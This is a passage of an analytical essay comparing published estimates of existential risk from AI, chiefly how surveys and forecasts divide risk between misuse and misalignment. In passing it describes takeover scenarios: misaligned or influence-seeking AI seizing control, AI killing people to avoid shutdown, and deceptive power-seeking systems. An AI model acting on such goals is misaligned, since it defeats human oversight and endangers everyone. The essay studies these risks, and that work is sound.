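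The risks in the table are probably somewhat correlated, because a great-power war would raise several of them at once. Ord estimates that great-power war contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century, although it has no row of its own. The nuclear war row is only 0.1%, so most of that contribution must come through other dangers, such as biological weapons or a reckless race to build AI. Ord's Appendix D covers how such overlaps affect the value of reducing a single risk.

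The two readings differ little when the risks are this small, but would differ more if the risks were larger. The next table applies Ord's factor of 3 to every row at once.

| Size of every row | Total if the rows add up | Total if independent or successive |
|---|---|---|
| One third of Ord's estimate | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Ord's estimate | 19.0% | 17.8% |
| Three times Ord's estimate | 57.0% | 47.2% |

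The AI estimate would not change much either. The change would be largest if advanced AI came after all the other dangers. In that case, if the published 10% is a first-event probability, the probability conditional on survival is 10 ÷ 91.0, or 11.0%. If the 10% is already conditional on survival, the first-event probability is 10% × 91.3%, or 9.1%. For engineered pandemics, the same two calculations give 4.0% and 2.8%, compared with the published 3.3%. All four results are well within a factor of 3 of the published figures.

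The mismatch matters more when calculating AI's share of the risk. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Total existential risk*, which cites Ord's chapter 6, describes the total as a way to compare dangers by how much each contributes to it. Dividing AI's 10% by the stated total of 16.7% gives a share of 60%, but doing the same for every row gives shares that add up to 114%, when they should add up to 100%. Dividing by the sum of the rows instead gives AI 53%. That is a true share only if the rows are first-event probabilities, though the other readings give similar answers here.

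### Where misuse of AI belongs in the table

The table has no row for misuse of AI. The nearest is "unaligned artificial intelligence", and Aird doubts that the book ever defines "unaligned" precisely. Aird lists five things that the row might cover:

- AI that is not even trying to follow its operators' instructions or values.
- AI that is trying to follow them but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- AI that successfully serves its operators at the expense of everyone else. If the operators are malicious or hungry for power, this is misuse.
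- AI that serves what humanity believes it values, when this differs from what it truly values or would value on reflection.
- AI that is not an agent but causes harm as a by-product of its intended function, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord mostly discusses the risk of an AI system seizing control of the future, which he calls the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions "other threats", including "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems", but does not say whether the 1 in 10 estimate includes them. Aird sets out three possibilities.

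Under **Reading A**, the 1 in 10 estimate covers all five dangers. Misuse then accounts for an unknown part of it, and the risk from misalignment alone is below 10%.

Under Reading B, the 1 in 10 estimate covers only some of the dangers from AI, and the rest are negligible. Aird wonders how small "negligible" would have to be, since the table lists stellar explosions at 1 in a billion. Ord presumably considered misuse of AI more likely than that.

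On Reading C, the 1 in 10 covers only some of the dangers, and the others are not negligible but have no direct estimate. Misuse might then be part of another row, or it might be missing from both the table and the total.

Aird tentatively thinks that each of the first four dangers may contribute substantially, and that none outweighs the other three combined. If so, the true risk from AI could be well above 1 in 10 under readings B and C.

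The interview provides some evidence against reading A. Ord explains the 10% by comparing humanity's position with that of blackbirds and orangutans, which have no control over their own future because humans are more intelligent. The danger is that people create "something that knocks us out of that position". A dictator with an obedient AI would not fit this description well, because a human would still be in control. Ord also says in the 2024 talk that the book focused on the classic scenario of an AI agent that turns against humanity. Neither remark shows that the estimate excludes misuse, since Ord was explaining the main danger and may have left out smaller ones.

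Some kinds of AI misuse fit better in other rows. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that "engineered pandemics" include accidents in research that makes pathogens more dangerous, but that much of the risk comes from states that might develop diseases for war and from terrorists or cults that might try to kill everyone. If such a group used AI to design its pathogen, that would be both an engineered pandemic and a misuse of AI. Ord seems to count it as a pandemic, since the 2024 talk covers language models that help people make biological weapons in its section on pandemics, not its section on AI.

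A permanent dictatorship maintained by AI could belong under "other anthropogenic risks", which according to Aird covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Misuse in general fits less naturally under "unforeseen" risks, since Ord mentions it in the book, but that row could include kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. The two rows add up to 5.3%, more than a quarter of the sum of the whole table.

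Readers therefore cannot extract a probability of AI misuse from Ord's table, and the lack of a misuse row does not mean that Ord thinks the risk is close to zero. The 10% is also hard to compare with other people's estimates, because it covers several of Aird's five dangers. A survey figure for misalignment alone, or one of the forecasting-tournament figures that writers often quote alongside Ord's, may cover only one.

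### What Ord has said since

*The Precipice Revisited* repeats the estimates for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and unaligned AI. Ord gives no new numbers because the originals are heavily rounded and "none of them have moved that far". By February 2024 the risk from climate change had gone down, the risk from nuclear war had gone up, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed.

Ord considered AI's shift from game-playing agents to language models both good and bad. Language models were not inherently agents and had learnt a great deal about human values from their training text, but he expected people to turn them into powerful agents. Competition between the largest technology companies had made the situation worse, though growing interest from governments had helped. Ord's original 10% estimate already assumed that the world would respond to the danger, so new laws and safety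 institutes lower it only if they go further than he expected in 2020.

The talk does not divide the 1 in 10 between misalignment and misuse or explain how the estimate accounts for futures in which another catastrophe comes first.

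## Surveys that ask for the probability of each danger separately

Ord's table gives one person's estimates, whereas survey organisers can ask hundreds of people about each danger separately. The wording of each question should make clear whether respondents are giving an unconditional probability or one conditional on survival, but it is often ambiguous. It also matters whether the same people answered all the questions.

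### A part larger than the whole

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part. The survey had three versions of a question about extinction. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent ..." of humanity. The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year deadline to the general version.

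| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the control figure should be no higher than the general one. Subtracting the control figure from the general one should give the probability of extinction from all other AI causes, including misuse, but the result is −5% with the medians and −3.2% with the means.

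No respondent saw more than one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for the difference between the two groups' means, so a gap of 3.2 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 edition of the survey, with only about 150 people per version, had a gap of 4.8 points in the same direction.

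The wording is the more likely cause. Naming a mechanism can make a danger easier to imagine and so seem more probable. Some respondents may also have read the control version as a conditional question about how likely extinction is if humans cannot control advanced AI. Grace and colleagues found large framing effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents' forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116.

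The format of a question matters too. Almost all respondents also divided 100% among the possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that such AI will exist. They gave a mean of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. That is little more than half the 16.2% from the general extinction question, even though the category should cover nearly everything in that question and assuming that the technology arrives should, if anything, raise the figure. A difference between groups is unlikely to explain the gap this time, because the people who answered the general question were a random subset of the same respondents. Having to divide up 100% may have led respondents to give extinction less.

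None of the extinction questions has a survival condition or asks respondents to imagine a world without other dangers. AI can cause extinction only if nothing else has done so already, so the literal answer is a first-event probability. But respondents may not have read the questions so literally, because the survey's questions about when machines would outperform people at every task told them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which rules out most earlier catastrophes. Anyone who applied that assumption to the extinction questions too gave an answer closer to a conditional-on-survival probability.

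If the same people had answered both versions with first-event probabilities, one mean could be subtracted from the other. Means of 15% for AI in general and 10% for loss of control would leave 5% for other causes. Misuse would account for at most that 5%, which would also include any accidents and systemic failures that respondents did not regard as a loss of control.

Comparing the medians could still be misleading. Suppose three respondents give 2%, 5% and 40% for AI in general, and 1%, 5% and 5% for loss of control. Both medians are 5%, which seems to imply that other AI-related causes add no risk, although the third respondent gives those causes 35%.

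The survey asked how much concern misuse deserved, but did not ask for its probability. In a question about the next thirty years, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario could cause concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. These answers therefore cannot supply the probability that the subtraction leaves unknown.

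Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reused the general question but told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The 89 respondents had come to a talk at Harvard in March 2026 based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk and 60–80% after it. The added condition concerns government policy, not surviving other dangers, so these figures are not conditional on survival. It is also unclear how much the condition raised them, because the audience was self-selected and the researchers had answered the general question more than two years earlier. The question also doesn't separate misuse from misalignment.

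### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on the dangers, and half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams and revised their answers. Rose Hadshar gives the participants' median forecasts in a summary written with the institute.

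The AI extinction question asked how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A companion question asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the forecasts for 2100:

| Danger | Group | Over 10% of people die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
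| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the superforecasters' figures | | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% |

The extinction question is about a first-event probability, like the general question in Grace and colleagues' survey, but the risks are so small that conditioning on survival would hardly change the answer. If the superforecasters put the risk from everything except AI at 0.62%, and all of that risk came before the risk from AI, their 0.38% for AI would become 0.382% conditional on survival. The experts' figure is eight times as high because the two groups have different beliefs about AI. A misplaced survival condition would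 have too small an effect to explain the difference.

The groups' track records give little help in choosing between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

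The definition of extinction makes a bigger difference than any survival condition. If a dictator used AI to rule eight billion people forever, that would not count as extinction, and neither would a misaligned AI taking control but leaving most people alive. The superforecasters' 0.38% therefore leaves out some of the main misuse and misalignment scenarios. Grace and colleagues' question includes permanent disempowerment, and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe covers both the dictator and the misaligned AI.

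The tournament's AI figure combines misuse and misalignment in unstated proportions. Forecasters' written arguments described AI systems that kill people to avoid being shut down, but also a military cyberweapon that escapes its makers' control and AI applied to existing dangers such as war and pathogens.

A pathogen that terrorists design with AI could be counted under either engineered pathogens or AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes another tournament question, on the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen "will be the cause of death" for more than 1% of humanity within five years. The phrase "the cause" does not make clear how to classify deaths to which both a pathogen and an AI system contributed. Some forecasters mentioned pathogens in their arguments about AI, including a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release. The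 pathogen figures in the table come from a one-off survey after the tournament, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Participants therefore gave their AI and pathogen estimates at different times, and could have counted the same attack in both.

For extinction, the overlap between AI and engineered pathogens is negligible. Adding the whole engineered-pathogen figure to the AI figure would raise it only from 0.38% to 0.39%. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, the same addition would raise the AI figure from 2.13% to 2.93%. If forecasters had already counted all engineered-pathogen risk under AI, the AI figure without it would be 1.33%.

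Asking separately about the total should help show whether the rows overlap. Ord's rows add up to more than his total, but the superforecasters' extinction figures add up to less than half of theirs. Part of the difference may come from dangers that are not in the table, and part from using medians. Suppose three forecasters each give a different danger 1% and the other two 0%. The median for every danger is zero, although all three forecasters put the total at 1%. Medians can therefore add up to less than the total even if each forecaster's own figures add up correctly, and they can hide overlaps for the same reason.

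Shares of the total risk calculated from these surveys are unreliable. AI accounts for 38% of the superforecasters' stated total extinction risk, but 81% of the sum of their separate figures. A typical superforecaster might not give either share.

After the tournament, participants also answered follow-up questions that assumed AGI arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who took part, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among the experts it rose from 2% to 6%. These are not estimates of AI risk alone, because the follow-up asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause, which would include extinction from a nuclear war in 2090. The assumption is also partly a survival condition, since people must survive long enough to build AGI. The risk from other causes is so low that neither the unnamed cause nor the survival condition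 is likely to account for much of the increase.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked about dangers one at a time before the tournament did, in an informal survey at a conference in Oxford in 2008. Hadshar cites the survey's figures of 5% for superintelligent AI causing extinction by 2100 and 5% for it killing a billion people. The equal figures suggest that respondents expected an AI able to kill a billion people to kill everyone. The superforecasters of 2022 distinguished sharply between the two outcomes, partly because they doubted that AI would track down people in remote places. Neither the Oxford survey nor the tournament divided the risk from AI by who or what had directed it.

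### Catastrophes that can happen more than once

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives separate figures for misuse and misalignment. Between September and November 2025, the researchers consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each of the study's 24 risks that fell within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios, "business as usual" and one with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

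| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The figure of about 17% for misalignment is not stated directly. It follows from the 9% and the reported fall of 8 percentage points.

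These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, mainly because "catastrophic" has a much lower threshold. The tournament's experts gave AI only a 0.35% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, whereas in this survey more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion would qualify. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testers pointed out that some risks already cost more than that each year. The same level includes existential threats and permanent authoritarian rule, so one percentage can cover both an expensive cyberattack and human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different definitions make such comparisons difficult.

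The lower threshold also changes what kind of probability the experts were giving, because a catastrophe of this size can happen more than once. A $100 billion cyberattack in 2027 would not prevent a misaligned AI from causing another catastrophe in 2029. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore the chance that they cause a catastrophe at some point in the five years, whether or not another risk has already caused one. This does not exactly match any of the four quantities, which were all defined for a catastrophe that can happen only once. It is not a first-event probability or conditional on survival, and it is not a stand-alone probability because the experts did not have to imagine a world without the other risks.

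First-event probabilities would be a little lower. If the chances of 21% and 17% are independent and refer to separate events, both catastrophes happen in 3.6% of futures and at least one happens in 34.4%. If each comes first in half of the futures where both happen, the first-event probabilities are 19.2% for weapons and cyberattacks and 15.2% for misalignment.

The full set of ratings cannot be added up in the same way as first-event probabilities. Eighteen of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and the other six have more than 5%, so the sum is at least 210%. This means that, on average, at least 2.1 of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The expected number of separate catastrophes could be lower, because a single event can count under several risks. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat its rivals, regulators fail to stop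 it, and terrorists use it to make a bioweapon. That one catastrophe would count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

The definitions make such overlaps unavoidable. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or accidents, so it includes parts of both misuse and misalignment. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI which helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. They warn that the panel never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The minimum ratings would put that chance at 89% if the risks were independent, but it would be only 21.5% if every catastrophe also counted under the highest-rated risk.

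Comparing two ratings is safer than adding up all 24. The study defines weapons and cyberattacks as people using AI as a weapon or to develop one, so this category is clearly misuse. It is rated at 21%, higher than misalignment at 17%. The study lists disinformation and fraud as separate kinds of misuse, and an AI-assisted seizure of power could fall under power centralisation. The figure for misuse as a whole could therefore be well above 21%, but it can't be calculated because the categories overlap.

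The four-point lead is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the misalignment figure. Different but overlapping groups of specialists rated the two risks, with 84 panellists claiming expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be especially worried about the risks they study. A million deaths or a huge financial loss may also be easier to picture from a cyberattack than from a misaligned AI. The ratings are good evidence that these experts take misuse about as seriously as misalignment over the next five years, but they do not show how the experts would divide the risk of extinction between the two.

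## Surveys that assume a catastrophe and ask what caused it

To find out how experts divide the risk between misuse and misalignment, a survey can ask them to assume that AI has caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each possible cause is. Their answers are probabilities conditional on a catastrophe having happened. The forecasting website Metaculus has asked questions like this.

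### A share can change when the danger does not

Epidemiologists call the same quantity "proportionate mortality", the percentage of deaths that each cause accounts for. In the training course *Principles of Epidemiology*, the CDC, the US public health agency, points out that these percentages are not mortality rates, because they divide by the number of deaths and not by the number of people. Its data for the United States in 2002 show how far apart the two can be:

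| | Everyone | Ages 25–44 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes, per 100,000 people | 847.3 | 156.2 |
| Deaths from accidents, per 100,000 people | 37.0 | 34.5 |
| Accidents as a share of all deaths | 4.4% | 22.1% |

Accidents made up five times as large a share of deaths among 25- to 44-year-olds as in the whole population, but only because people of that age rarely died of anything else. They were slightly less likely than average to die in an accident.

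Shares of AI catastrophes behave in the same way. Suppose the first-event probability of misalignment is 9% and that of misuse is 1%, which gives misuse a share of 10%. If better alignment research cut the 9% to 1% and misuse stayed at 1%, the share for misuse would rise to 50%, even though the total risk would have fallen from 10% to 2%. Conversely, people who become more worried about misalignment will give misuse a smaller share even if their worry about misuse has not changed.

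### What AI safety researchers answered in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report the best-known survey of this kind. In August 2020 they contacted 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 answered. Respondents gave probabilities for five scenarios and for "other scenarios", assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred:

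- **"Superintelligence"**, named after Nick Bostrom's book. A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and once they are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AIs pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
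- **War.** Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe deliberately with AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons.
- **Misuse.** People intentionally misuse AI, other than in a war that AI brought about.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15–18% and 25%, because a few very large answers raise a mean but not a median.

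The first three scenarios are all kinds of misalignment, and the median respondent gave the three together 50%. (The three separate medians add up to 37.5% at most, another case of medians that do not add up.) Misuse looks about as likely as the other scenarios partly because the survey splits misalignment into three, so the similar figures do not mean that these researchers thought misuse about as likely as misalignment.

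An item's rank on a list, and how it compares with the next item, depend on how finely the other items are divided. Gjertsen, Bruzzone and Griffiths (2019) show this in *Burden of suicide presented as one of the leading causes of death*, using deaths in the European Union in 2014. When they treated all circulatory diseases as one cause and all cancers as another, these were the top two causes, with 37.1% and 26.4% of deaths respectively. When they split both groups into specific diseases, the top cause was stroke and related diseases, with only 8.5%. They also split accidents, and suicide fell from 11th place to 15th, although its share was 1.2% on both lists.

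This survey also defines misuse more narrowly than most discussions do. If a government deliberately used AI weapons to wipe out its enemies in a war that AI had brought about, that would count as war. The mean answers for war and misuse were similar, so counting all of war as misuse would roughly double the share for misuse. That would overstate misuse, because AI could help start a nuclear war without anyone using AI to do harm.

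Some catastrophes fit more than one scenario. The survey's definition of the easy-to-measure scenario excludes any case in which one of the first two also occurs, apparently even if it occurs later, so the shares are not strictly a measure of which scenario came first. The survey has no such rule for separating misuse from misalignment. If terrorists released an AI to kill people and it then seized power for itself, one respondent might call this misuse and another "Superintelligence". Clarke acknowledged in a later comment that the scenarios overlap. A reader replied that the overlap between the three misalignment scenarios and the two driven by humans didn't seem very large. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the overlap.

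Respondents may also have assumed different catastrophes. Clarke and colleagues defined a catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AGI would have prevented, had one been built. The survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Whether they are counted affects each cause's share of the total. If AI catastrophes have a total probability of 10% and misuse accounts for 1.5 percentage points, misuse has a 15% share. Adding 2 points of preventable nuclear war to the total lowers that share to 12.5%.

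### Disagreement behind similar averages

Few respondents thought the scenarios were equally likely, although the means were close to the 16.7% that an even split among the six options would give each. Of the respondents, 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70% or more. A quarter of the answers for "Superintelligence" were at or below 5%, and another quarter were at or above 20%.

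Clarke and colleagues measure this disagreement by the average distance between an answer and the mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. For comparison, they note that it would have been about 28 points if respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

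The mix of respondents also affects the results. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 blog post about the unpublished full paper, reports that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried somewhat more about misalignment. The difference seemed to be roughly 10% versus 15%. A survey with more policy researchers would probably have given misuse a larger share.

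The same post also gives the total risk, which the shares leave out. The median respondent put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10%, but answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. A misuse share of 15% would therefore mean a first-event probability of 0.015% for the most optimistic respondent, 1.5% for one at the median and 15% for the most pessimistic.

Multiplying an average share by an average total gives only a rough estimate of the average respondent's view. For example, one respondent might give a total risk of 1% and a misuse share of 50%, which implies a 0.5% probability of a misuse catastrophe. Another might give a total of 50% and a share of 2%, which implies 1%. The average of their probabilities is 0.75%, but multiplying their average total (25.5%) by their average share (26%) gives 6.6%, almost nine times as high. An accurate average requires multiplying each respondent's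 total by their share before averaging.

Aird has added the survey's medians to the "conditional" sheet of the *Database of existential risk estimates*. The label is correct but can mislead, because the medians are conditional on a catastrophe having happened, not on humanity having survived the earlier dangers.

### Why most respondents had lowered "Superintelligence"

Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents how their views had changed since their first year in the field, and 69% said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may have come to expect other scenarios to happen first, rather than stopped believing in a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

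Suppose a researcher once gave "Superintelligence" 8% and everything else 2%, so that its share was 80%. The share could since have fallen in several ways:

| What changed | "Superintelligence" | Other scenarios | Share for "Superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 2% | 80% |
| The scenario itself seems less plausible | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Other scenarios seem more likely, but would come later | 8% | 8% | 50% |
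| Other scenarios seem more likely and would come first | 7.4% | 8% | 48% |

In the last row, "Superintelligence" can cause the catastrophe only in the 92% of futures where no other scenario has caused it first, so its probability is 92% of 8%, or 7.4%. Its share falls mostly because the other scenarios have become more likely, and their timing accounts for only 2 percentage points of the fall. As in Rozendal's climate example, when the total risk is about 10%, the median in this survey, earlier catastrophes can reduce a later one's probability by at most about a tenth.

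Even a small effect could help to explain the 69%, because that figure counts everyone who had lowered their estimate by any amount. It is also unclear whether respondents were thinking of the share or the unconditional probability. In the third row of the table, the share drops by 30 points while the probability stays the same. The finding is weak evidence that AI safety researchers had changed their minds about how an AI might become superintelligent, and better evidence that they had come to take a wider range of dangers seriously.

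A related argument in an Astral Codex Ten post is that misuse and war should rank above the more speculative scenarios because people could destroy humanity before the more futuristic dangers arrive. How much this ordering matters also depends on the size of the risks. If misuse comes first, and misuse and misalignment each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if none has happened yet, misuse accounts for 51% of catastrophes. If each has a 50% chance, misuse accounts for 67%.

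### When respondents may name only one cause

A survey can also ask for just the most likely cause. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put such a question to 241 AI language models from 33 developers. Each model first answered the general extinction question from Grace and colleagues' survey. It then had to assume that this outcome had occurred and choose exactly one of four primary causes:

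| Cause | What it covers | Answers naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | AI that humans cannot control, for example because it seeks power or deceives them | 88% |
| AI race | Competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it | 10% |
| Organisational risks | Accidents, leaks, thefts and a poor safety culture | 1% |
| Malicious use | People intentionally using AI to cause widespread harm | 0% |

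The last column gives the percentage of answers that ranked each cause first, not the probability of that cause. The median estimate of the total risk was 10%, but multiplying it by the percentages in that column, which gives 8.8% for rogue AI and zero for malicious use, does not produce the models' estimates of those risks.

Suppose every respondent thinks that a catastrophe would have a 60% chance of being due to rogue AI, 25% to misuse and 15% to an AI race. All of them will name rogue AI:

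| | Rogue AI | Misuse | AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that every respondent gives | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Respondents who name it as the primary cause | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| First-event probability, if the total risk is 10% | 6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

A cause that nobody names can have any share below 50%, since at 50% no other cause could be more likely. With a total risk of 10%, a result of 0% for misuse is therefore compatible with a first-event probability from zero to almost 5%. The result can also stay the same when opinions change. If every respondent raised misuse from 25% to 42% and lowered rogue AI to 43%, misuse would still get 0% of the answers, but moving one more point from rogue AI to misuse would give it 100%.

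The format alone could produce much of the contrast with the 2020 survey. A researcher who assigned a combined 50% to the three misalignment scenarios and 12% to misuse would have to choose rogue AI in Kauk's version, and the 12% would not appear in the results.

Kauk's data do provide weak evidence that malicious use was not a close second to rogue AI. Kauk asked every model the question five times at each of its reasoning settings, and in 28% of these sets of five the model did not name the same cause every time. If models had often treated malicious use as nearly as likely as rogue AI, some of the varying answers should have named it, but almost none did. A share of 45% for malicious use is therefore unlikely, but we can't tell from these answers whether the share was closer to 25% or 2%.

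Choosing a single cause also leaves out others that contributed. The prompt said that the four causes can interact and instructed the models to choose the most important driver. If thieves stole an AI model and ordered it to attack a rival country, and the AI then escaped their control, malicious people, poor security and rogue AI would all have contributed. The category definitions also place theft by malicious actors under organisational risks, so some catastrophes that begin with malicious people may not count as malicious use.

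Death statistics have the same limitation, because official tables record one underlying cause for each death. Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, found that high blood pressure was the underlying cause of 2.2 deaths per 100,000 people. When they counted every death certificate that mentioned it, the figure rose to 76.4, making it the fourth leading cause of death. This method counts most deaths more than once, since certificates listed an average of 3.4 causes in 2017. Bishop and colleagues therefore also assigned half of each death to the underlying cause and divided the other half among the contributing causes. High blood pressure then accounted for 12.5 deaths per 100,000, and the figures for all causes again added up to total mortality. Survey respondents could similarly divide 100% among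 the causes of an AI catastrophe.

### Why 241 models are not 241 opinions

The models' estimates of the total risk varied far less than those of human experts. The middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers who had answered the same question. This agreement would be impressive if the models had produced their estimates independently.

Kauk gives several reasons to think they did not. The training data may contain the survey question and published answers to it, and 18% of the models' explanations mention surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers' alignment methods also shape what a model says about AI. The 10% matches Ord's estimate for unaligned AI and Carlsmith's revised estimate, both widely quoted, although Kauk does not trace it to a particular source. The models may likewise have chosen rogue AI because people have written so much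 about it.

Shared sources greatly reduce the value of extra respondents. If the errors of n estimates all have the same variance and any two have correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For 241 models, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about ten independent estimates, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but models trained on much of the same text could easily have a high one.

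More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and this pattern is harder to explain as simple repetition. The estimates rose from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models draw partly on some knowledge of their own abilities, but notes that price is an imperfect measure of capability and that the pattern does not establish this explanation. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained without published estimates.

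## Forecasts and personal estimates, with and without a survival condition

Individual researchers and small forecasting groups write their own questions, so each can choose a different event, deadline and condition. Many of the estimates people still quote date from 2022 to 2024. Newer estimates often describe a different event, so they do not always replace the older ones.

### Samotsvety's 25% and 38%

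Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites. In September 2022, eleven of its members answered several questions about AI, including these two:

| Question | Combined forecast | Range | Combined forecast of five members from outside effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" | 25% | 3–91.5% | 14% |
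| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | 23% |

Concern about AI is common in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, so the group calculated a separate result for members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before they joined.

"APS" comes from Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which most of the forecasters had read. It stands for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion; it makes and carries out plans; and it understands what it could do with power over people.

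The phrase "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" is a survival condition. It excludes every future in which a catastrophe strikes before APS systems exist, but not futures in which one strikes only later. If a dictator used an APS system to seize the world in 2060, and this prevented a misaligned AI from taking over, that future would count as one without a misaligned takeover. The 25% is therefore conditional on surviving dangers such as nuclear war until APS systems exist, but it works like a first-event probability when the competing danger is misuse of APS systems.

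To remove the condition, a reader would multiply the 25% by the chance that no catastrophe comes before APS systems. Samotsvety gave no figure for that chance, but it can be estimated from two of the group's other forecasts. The group put transformative AI by 2100 at 81%, barring an earlier catastrophe, and AGI by 2100 at 73% without that condition. If transformative AI and AGI were the same thing, the chance of avoiding an earlier catastrophe would be 73 ÷ 81, or about 90%, and the 25% would become about 22.5%. The definitions are similar but not identical, so the estimate is rough. The correction is much smaller than the range of the individual forecasts.

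### Why the difference is not the risk of misuse

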